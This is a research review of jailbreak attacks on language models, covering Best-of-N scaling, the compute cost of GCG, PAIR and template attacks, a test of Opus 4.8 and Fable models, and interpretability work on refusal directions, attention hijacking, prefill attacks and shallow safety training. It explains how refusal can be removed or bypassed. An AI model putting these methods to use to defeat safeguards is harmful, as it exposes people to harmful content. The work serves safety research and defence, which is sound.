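Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then −log(success rate) falls as N^−b for a large number of attempts N. Under mild assumptions, no other kind of distribution produces that curve. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its results are consistent with this explanation. Attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of hard requests, and −log(success rate) fell faster than a power law.

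Because the curve depends on this distribution, a modest number of attempts per request can forecast a much larger attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities and extrapolate from n attempts to N with

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α

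where a small α means many very hard requests. With α at 0.3, a success rate of 40% after 100 attempts becomes 70% after 1,000. Their forecasts at 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can flip. Random character changes did worse than a trained attacker on GPT-4.1 mini when each had one attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

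Researchers disagree about how far these forecasts can be extrapolated. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the success probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law implies. If so, each tenfold increase in attempts would remove a growing share of the remaining failures, and a fixed power law would underestimate the attacker's success at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were in fact too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best. Biroli's model, fitted on up to 100 variations per request, predicted results at 10,000. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the embeddings, which an attacker without the weights can't do.

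Simple repetition accounts for only part of Best-of-N's success. With 500 attempts on text requests, Hughes and colleagues succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often using altered prompts as they did repeating the unaltered request, depending on the model. When they reused an altered prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A successful alteration seems to make a harmful answer more likely, but still less likely than not.

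### What an attempt costs

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's effort in arithmetic operations rather than attempts, because counting attempts would equate one random rewording with one GCG step, which evaluates more than a hundred candidates. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per model parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about twice that. The total includes the operations used by any attacker model and the judge. They plot the share of requests broken against cumulative computation and record how much computation an attack has used when it first breaks half the requests. A second measure, average efficiency, is the area under this curve divided by the total computation, and it can distinguish between two attacks that both stay below 50%.

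The compute figures below are in trillions of operations per request, averaged over the HarmBench requests. The template attack picks one of eight known jailbreak formats at random at each step.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Never reached 50% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

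On the 7B model, GCG used about ten times as much compute as PAIR and 18 times as much as templates. Between the two Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG but less than threefold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model far better against GCG than against templates. Much of that contrast, though, arises because each GCG step takes about 14 times as much compute on a model with 14 times as many parameters, even if the model is no harder to break, while the judge's compute stays the same. The success rates are better evidence of resistance. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the small model and 73% on the large one, while the template attack's was 99% and 94%.

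SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning on natural-language attacks. That training reduced PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Later training also undid some earlier protection in Tulu 3, an open 8B model released at several stages of post-training. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and 90% after the final round of reinforcement learning. All of these tests used small open models and at most ten steps. A standard GCG run uses 500 steps, so the results probably understate what GCG can achieve in a full run.

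### Claude Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

The most detailed test of recent closed models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through an ordinary interface, without access to weights or probabilities. The test set had 7,826 harmful intents (short statements of something harmful to request) in ten categories ranging from privacy to cybersecurity. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks.

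Franco ran TAP, PAIR and two attacks that use no feedback. In one, the attacker model reframes the request once using a persuasion strategy. The other applies six fixed transformations, including encodings, ciphers and stock role-play, to every request. During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged responses, and a response counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

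| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative revision (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rates for tree search and persuasion are calculated per intent, but those for obfuscation are calculated per attempt, with six attempts per intent and 46,956 in total on each model. The PAIR runs covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, so their results are not directly comparable with the rest.

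The models failed on different kinds of requests. With tree search and persuasion pooled, Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests and gave harmful help on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware. Fable 5.1 did so on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

These figures depend heavily on the judging. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of flagged responses, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. On the pooled attacks, the four-of-five rule gives rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 has the highest rate, at 10.39%. Requiring all five votes lowers the rates to 1.37%, 0.82% and 4.11%, respectively. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier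 Large Language Models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported a rate of 11.5% for tree search on Opus 4.8. Nobody has checked the judgements by hand on a large scale, and the panel never reviewed responses that the scoring model missed, so the count may omit some successes.

Franco also found that the models often returned nothing. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the pooled attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates, with 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Success rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search therefore came from replying less often.

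Some of the empty replies may come from classifiers separate from the model rather than from its safety training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and says the updated classifiers for Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests. Such blocking might also explain why the pooled success rate on cybersecurity was 0.28% for Fable 5, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. Franco's tests can't distinguish the model's own refusals from the effects of the safeguards around it.

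The jump in persuasion from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1 may also be due to changes in the attack setup. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a Qwen3 model, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer Qwen3.8 model. He also changed the scoring model that guided the tree search. He argues that a stronger attacker should have improved every attack about equally, but the increase was concentrated in persuasion. That argument is not conclusive, because a one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search gives a weaker writer several chances to recover. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the increase is due to the target model.

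### Coverage or effort?

The wide gap between obfuscation and the other attacks suggests that safety training now covers the best-known ways of disguising a request, but that search still finds wordings the training misses. Results from other companies' models show a similar gap. *aiXamine* (2026) gives robustness scores out of 100, where higher is safer, for PAIR and for two sets of fixed attacks.

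| Model | PAIR | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 84 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 99 | 97 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 | 20 | 95 | 96 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models here all score near the maximum on fixed attacks, but their scores against PAIR range from 20 to 99. A gap between the two scores is therefore not inevitable, at least for PAIR as this benchmark runs it. Safety training also does not cover every disguise. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a new cipher attack that elicited harmful detail from a Gemini 3 model, although according to the paper, Claude 5 and later models should be mostly unaffected.

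An attack that works on a few requests is also much less useful than one that works on nearly all. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its two search strategies found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with Franco's results, since hundreds of separate attacks can succeed without any single prompt that works across many requests.

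Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain why tree search outperformed obfuscation. With Franco's settings, a tree that grows from one prompt can send up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts to the target, while obfuscation had only six attempts per intent. If obfuscation also had 24 attempts, each with an independent 0.17% chance of success on Opus 4.8, it would break 4.0% of intents, less than half of tree search's rate. On Fable 5, the same calculation gives 0.9%, compared with 5.02% for tree search. These figures overestimate obfuscation's success, because some intents are much harder than others and repeating a fixed transformation adds little variety.

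Persuasion allows a closer comparison with obfuscation because, like a single obfuscation attempt, it sends one prompt and uses no feedback. Per attempt, it succeeded about 18 times as often as obfuscation on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. Persuasion does take more work per prompt, since a language model writes a new one for each intent. The method was published in 2024 and is well known, so safety training doesn't necessarily cover the techniques developers know about. Encodings and stock role-play leave a recognizable pattern whatever the request, which probably makes them easier to train against than a plausible reason written for one request.

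Tree search may have broken more intents than persuasion because it had more attempts, since Franco tried persuasion only once per intent. If each of 24 persuasive prompts had an independent 3.00% chance of success on Opus 4.8, together they would break 52% of intents. The real figure would be lower because almost no prompt works for some intents, but it could easily match the 8.52% for tree search. About half of the tree search's successes on the Fable models came in the first round, before the attacker had any feedback, although the totals in that analysis don't match the study's main counts. Giving persuasion as many attempts as tree search, with the same attacker model, would show whether the attacker benefits from feedback or only from more attempts.

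## What an optimized suffix changes inside the model

Success rates show that a suffix works, but not how. With an open model, researchers can record its internal activity with and without the suffix to see which changes accompany a successful attack. To find out which of those changes cause the attack to succeed, they have to alter the activity directly and check whether the response changes too.

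### The residual stream and attention

Chat models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers called an activation. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds something to it:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, so attention is the only part of a layer that carries information between positions. Attention consists of several heads. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and the ones before it, computes a vector from each of these tokens, and adds up the vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A token's influence therefore depends on the weight it gets and the size of its vector.

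Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens, which come before it. It can affect only later positions, starting with those of the chat template, a fixed set of tokens that the software puts around each message to mark who is speaking. The activation at the last template token determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

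### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations at these template positions on harmful and harmless requests. They ran each model on 128 requests of each kind and calculated, for every layer and template position,

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The resulting vectors were tested on another 32 requests of each kind. The refusal direction is the vector that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

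The team used it in two experiments. The first removes whatever part of an activation x lies along the direction, at every layer and position. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, the refusal direction were (1, 0), and a request's activation were (4, 1). The dot product r̂ · x is 4, so the refusal component is (4, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1). The second number, which might carry information about the topic, stays the same. In a real model, activations have thousands of numbers, and the refusal direction usually involves many of them.

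The second experiment adds r to the activations of a harmless request, at the layer r came from. If r were (3, 0), an activation of (1, 2) would become (4, 2), and its first number would look like that of a harmful request.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made them produce harmful answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, these results are causal evidence that the direction controls refusal.

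Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before the team built the change into its weights and 79.8% after. But the edit did not always eliminate refusal, and some of Llama 2's refusals evidently had another source. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one.

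Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is a set of directions in which every positive combination also controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off, with the model refusing more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing a direction left other refusal components in place. The paper attributes these results to a core of features shared by all refusals, plus features specific to each kind that mostly affect how the refusal sounds. A single direction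 can therefore be enough to switch off refusal in many models, even though it is not the only thing that produces refusal.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for what it does and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later separated two signals. One, at the end of the instruction, marks the request as harmful, and the other, at the template tokens that follow, produces the refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

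A signal that researchers can read from a model may also have no effect on its behavior. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models, the largest being Qwen 3.6 27B. The classifiers could distinguish requests that call for refusal from acceptable ones using activations from well before the final layer. Collu and colleagues note that this doesn't show the model uses the information. The classifiers' labels also describe the kind of request, not whether the model refused it.

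### From the suffix to the last tokens before the reply

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix left the activation at the last template token strongly aligned with the refusal direction, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to this direction contributed much less with the adversarial suffix in place, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

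The random suffixes rule out that any extra text would have had the same effect. But the experiment changed only the input, so it can't show that the shift in attention made the model comply.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They took 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Gemma 2 2B and stopped the final template tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer. The attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text, such as the affirmative opening of the reply, stopped the attacks only occasionally. The researchers also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

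They next measured how much of what attention adds at the last template token comes from the suffix. If y is the total that attention adds there in some layer, and y_s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

D = (y_s · y) / (y · y)

If y is (2, 1) and y_s is (2, 0.5), the dominance D is 4.5 / 5, or 0.9, and the request and everything else contribute the remaining 0.1. In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten ones that pressed the model to cooperate. In some layers, the GCG suffixes supplied nearly all of the attention output. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

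More universal suffixes tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance peaked at 0.55 in layer 20. It persisted among attempts that ended in refusal, so strong hijacking isn't simply a by-product of a successful attack. But this is only a moderate correlation, and some suffixes with high dominance work on few requests.

Two interventions suggest that the relationship is at least partly causal. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes that attract attention, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The team also took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its size. A set of attacks that had succeeded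 60% of the time then succeeded 9% of the time on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, a known quirk of transformers, may explain why a string of nonsense attracts so much attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al.) defines them as tokens that receive disproportionately high attention despite carrying little meaning. The usual example is the marker at the beginning of a text, but other tokens can become sinks too.

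*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 study of several models and suffix attacks, found that the tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 20% to about 75%, and an 84% cut would take a rate of 50% to 8%. The results are causal because the researchers altered the sinks' influence directly.

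The study also connects attention to the refusal direction. Each sink token slightly changes the residual stream along that direction, and these changes add up over many layers to suppress the refusal signal. If losing this signal makes the model comply, restoring it should bring refusals back. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B by amplifying the refusal direction while a GCG suffix was present. Attack success on 100 harmful requests fell from 41% to 18%, with no increase in over-refusal. But a second judge put the success rate before amplification at only 16%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

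Whether the model refuses depends on more than the amount of attention. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that attention heads involved in safety are robust to removal but vulnerable to misdirection. This may be because other heads can make up for one that contributes nothing, whereas a misdirected head still writes to the residual stream. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the harmful request falls during jailbreaks, and proposes countering this by sharpening the model's attention over the user's prompt.

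The strongest evidence against a simple attention account comes from putting the optimized string before the request instead of after it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimize these prefixes and tested 100 requests per model. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen 2.5 7B (60% against 45%), less often on Mistral 7B (71% against 94%), and at a similar rate on Llama 2 7B (35% against 40%). When a prefix worked on Llama 2, most layers still put more attention weight on the request than on the prefix, and only the earlier layers favored the prefix.

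This is consistent with the experiments on suffixes, but it limits what they can explain. A prefix comes before the request, so it can alter the activations at the request's tokens. The model could then attend to the request and still get a distorted version of it. Eddoubi and colleagues also measured only attention weights, averaged over the tokens of the affirmative opening. A token with a small weight can still contribute a large vector, and Ben-Tov and colleagues took the size and direction of these vectors into account.

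### Why changing the opening words can be enough

The suffix acts mostly on the positions just before the reply, and therefore mostly affects the reply's first words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training also mostly affects those words, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then added refusal phrases to the start of replies from base models, which have been through pre-training but not safety training. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts as a refusal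 usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it only makes the first few words of a refusal likely.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, and measured how much the predictions for token k differed:

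D_k = Σ p_safe(v) · log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum, taken over every token v in the vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when the two versions make identical predictions. If there were only two tokens, one that refuses and one that helps, the base model might give them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 at the start of a reply, and the safety-trained model 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence would then be about 2.2. Later in the answer, if the base model gave 0.1 and 0.9 again but the safety-trained model gave 0.12 and 0.88, the divergence would be about 0.002.

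For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had changed the model's predictions relatively little once a harmful answer was under way. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example responses don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses the model generates itself. Once these nearly always begin with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would write after a different opening.

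The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening words times the probability of the rest, given that opening. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never give the harmful answer, but an attacker who can supply the opening would get the rest 90% of the time.

People who run an open model control how it generates text, so they can write the first words of its reply themselves, without any search. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note that these prefill attacks have received little systematic attention, even though open models depend mainly on their internal safeguards. When Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful help 42.1% of the time, up from 0% without them. GCG works indirectly, using a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin with a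 compliant opening itself.

The opening of a response can make refusal less likely even if it doesn't sound agreeable. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models become less likely to refuse dangerous multiple-choice questions when they have to answer with a single letter, which leaves no room for an apology.

### Training a model to recover

If the weakness comes from training that stops after a few tokens, training on later tokens should reduce it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In half of the training draws, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, the software inserted the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and the model learned to break off and refuse. The loss was

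0.2 × average of [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × average of [−log p(y′ | x′)]

where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the response that the original model gave to it. The second term discourages the model from changing its ordinary answers.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
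| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The rates are the percentages of responses that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harmfulness score. The model's general helpfulness fell slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A different training method also affected later tokens in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with models trained by direct preference optimization, a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, its measure of how strongly training suppressed each token averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill attacks better.

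Experiments that undo safety training provide further support. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original predictions, which was much stronger on the first five tokens than on the rest. With the penalty, full fine-tuning on such examples produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without it.

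But recovery training was much less effective against GCG than against prefilled openings. After the training, prefilled harmful openings almost never led to harmful answers, yet GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. If a suffix only produced the opening words, GCG should have become almost as ineffective as prefilling.

The experiments on Gemma 2 also support this. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an affirmative opening into the reply, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. GCG suffixes still succeeded more often than random ones. For most suffixes, cutting the connection between the suffix and the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of these attacks. Later tokens of the reply can attend to the template positions, so a change there could affect the response well beyond its first word. This would also help explain Zhu and colleagues' finding that an affirmative opening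 was often not enough to get a full harmful answer from newer models.

Models may also have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce a reply into the middle of harmful responses. Activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text far better than activations at the response's own tokens, and the distinction became clearer as the response grew longer.

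### How well the explanations fit together

The findings can form a single causal chain. Suffix tokens draw attention at the template positions, so less of the refusal signal reaches the last of them. This makes an affirmative opening likely, and safety training has done little to prevent the harmful text that follows. Each link has some experimental support, but the evidence for different links comes mostly from different models.

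| Finding | Models | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or adding the refusal direction changes refusal | 13 chat models, 1.8B to 72B | Intervention on activations |
| A suffix lowers the refusal signal and shifts attention | Qwen 1.8B Chat | Recording, with random suffixes as a control |
| Cutting attention to the suffix stops the attack | Gemma 2 2B | Intervention on attention |
| More universal suffixes have more dominance | Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Correlation |
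| Amplifying the refusal direction reduces attack success | Mistral 7B | Intervention on activations |
| Safety training changes the first tokens most | Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B | Comparison of predictions |
| A harmful opening leads to harmful answers | Llama 2 7B Chat | Intervention on the reply |

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes at the template positions, but left open which directions that contribution strengthens and how the MLPs process it. The study of attention sinks partly fills this gap by linking the sinks to the refusal direction. A stricter test would use the same model to block attention to the suffix, check that the refusal signal returns, and then remove only that signal to see whether the attack succeeds again.

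The chain also explains little about attacks in ordinary language. Handwritten prompts that pressed Gemma 2 to cooperate didn't dominate attention the way GCG suffixes did, although such prompts can work as jailbreaks. Persuasion changes the meaning of the request and may work without hiding the request from the model. Measures based on the refusal direction help predict which suffixes transfer between models, but they don't yet explain why a suffix works on one harmful request and not on a similar one.

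These studies also don't explain why some models resist. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 500 steps of GCG succeeded on 41% of requests to Mistral 7B, 6.7% of those to Qwen 2.5 7B and none of those to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1's safety training may have made its attention harder to capture or its refusal less dependent on one direction. Alternatively, the search may have been too weak.

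### Larger models and models that reason

Researchers have studied the refusal direction in larger models than they have used to study how suffixes work. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied a suffix in a model with 1.8 billion, and the main experiments on hijacking used a model with 2 billion. Outsiders can't run such experiments on closed models because the experiments require access to the activations.

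Reasoning models pose a different difficulty because they write a chain of thought before they answer. The first token after the prompt is therefore not the start of the reply, and refusal may be determined at many points in the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied less than answers from different chains, which would not happen if refusal were determined before the reasoning began.

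In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning could be decisive. For one request, the answers averaged 0.98 on StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale after one opening sentence and 0.00 after another with almost the same meaning. This resembles the way ordinary chat models depend on the opening words of their answers, except that here the opening words are in the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually. Both results come from requests that the team selected because the chain of thought determined the outcome, so they don't show how often this happens.

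Removing the refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. It also typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

The refusal signal can also change while a model reasons. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, the signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are again template tokens. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 had better scores and showed little or no drop. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that in models including GPT-OSS-20B, the signal weakens as the reasoning before a harmful request gets longer.

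Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. Three of their four models were trained this way. The fourth was not, but it was also larger, so they can't tell whether training or size explains how it differed from the others. If training is the reason, results from small imitation-trained models, which take little compute to study and are widely used in safety research, could be a poor guide to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

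## Whether different models share the same weakness

GCG fits a suffix to the weights of one model or a few, yet some suffixes also work on models with other weights. If models from different companies fail on the same strange inputs, the cause is probably something their data or training have in common. An attack that works on only one model may reveal little more than a quirk of that model's weights.

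### Features or bugs

Research on images offers an influential explanation for transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that image datasets contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They called these patterns non-robust features because tiny changes to the pixels can alter them. A classifier trained for accuracy will tend to rely on them, and an adversarial change swaps one class's patterns for another's. As Zou and colleagues point out, this would also explain transfer, since models with different architectures are likely to learn the same patterns.

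Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence came from relabelled images. They altered each training picture until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then gave the picture that label. For example, they labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat after changing it almost invisibly so that the classifier called it a cat. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It could hardly have learned to recognize cats from anything except the patterns that the attack had added to pictures of other things.

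In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make jailbreaks for language models out of harmless material. They took 1,000 harmless requests, had Llama 2 7B Chat write the answers either as poems or as lists of points, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful. For each style, they optimized one suffix to make a model answer in that style whatever the request. Nothing in this search referred to harm or refusal. They then added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests.

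They made each suffix in two forms, one of ordinary tokens and one of embedding vectors. A search can adjust embedding vectors smoothly, but nobody can type them into a chat window. In the table, "style" is the share of 500 harmless requests answered in the intended style, and "harmful" is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Suffix | Llama 2, style | Llama 2, harmful | Mistral 7B, style | Mistral 7B, harmful |
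|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| List, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| List, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On Llama 2, the list suffixes worked as jailbreaks and the poem suffixes didn't, although both controlled the style. To see why, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final hidden state for the request alone, the suffix alone and the two together. With the poem suffixes, the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the request's state and 0.54 with the suffix's. With the list suffixes, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.78, so the suffix had largely displaced the request. Another, simpler reason may be that a numbered list leaves less room than a poem for a refusal, and safety training acts mostly on the opening words of a response.

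Zhao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, optimizing suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then appending them to harmless requests to see what else the suffixes did. One suffix made answers look like programs in the language BASIC, and another made them repetitive. These two changed the style of 54% to 63% of harmless answers and succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. But the researchers chose these two by reading the responses, and they concede that some other suffixes had no effect they could recognize.

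*Between the Bars* describes jailbreaks found by gradient search as "bugs" that induce "features". The jailbreak strings were far outside the text a model normally handles, even compared with strings of very similar meaning, and a clustering program could separate the two kinds of string without labels. Their effects were more orderly. The jailbreak strings were similar in meaning to the outputs they produced, and steering made the models more or less susceptible to jailbreaks without further training.

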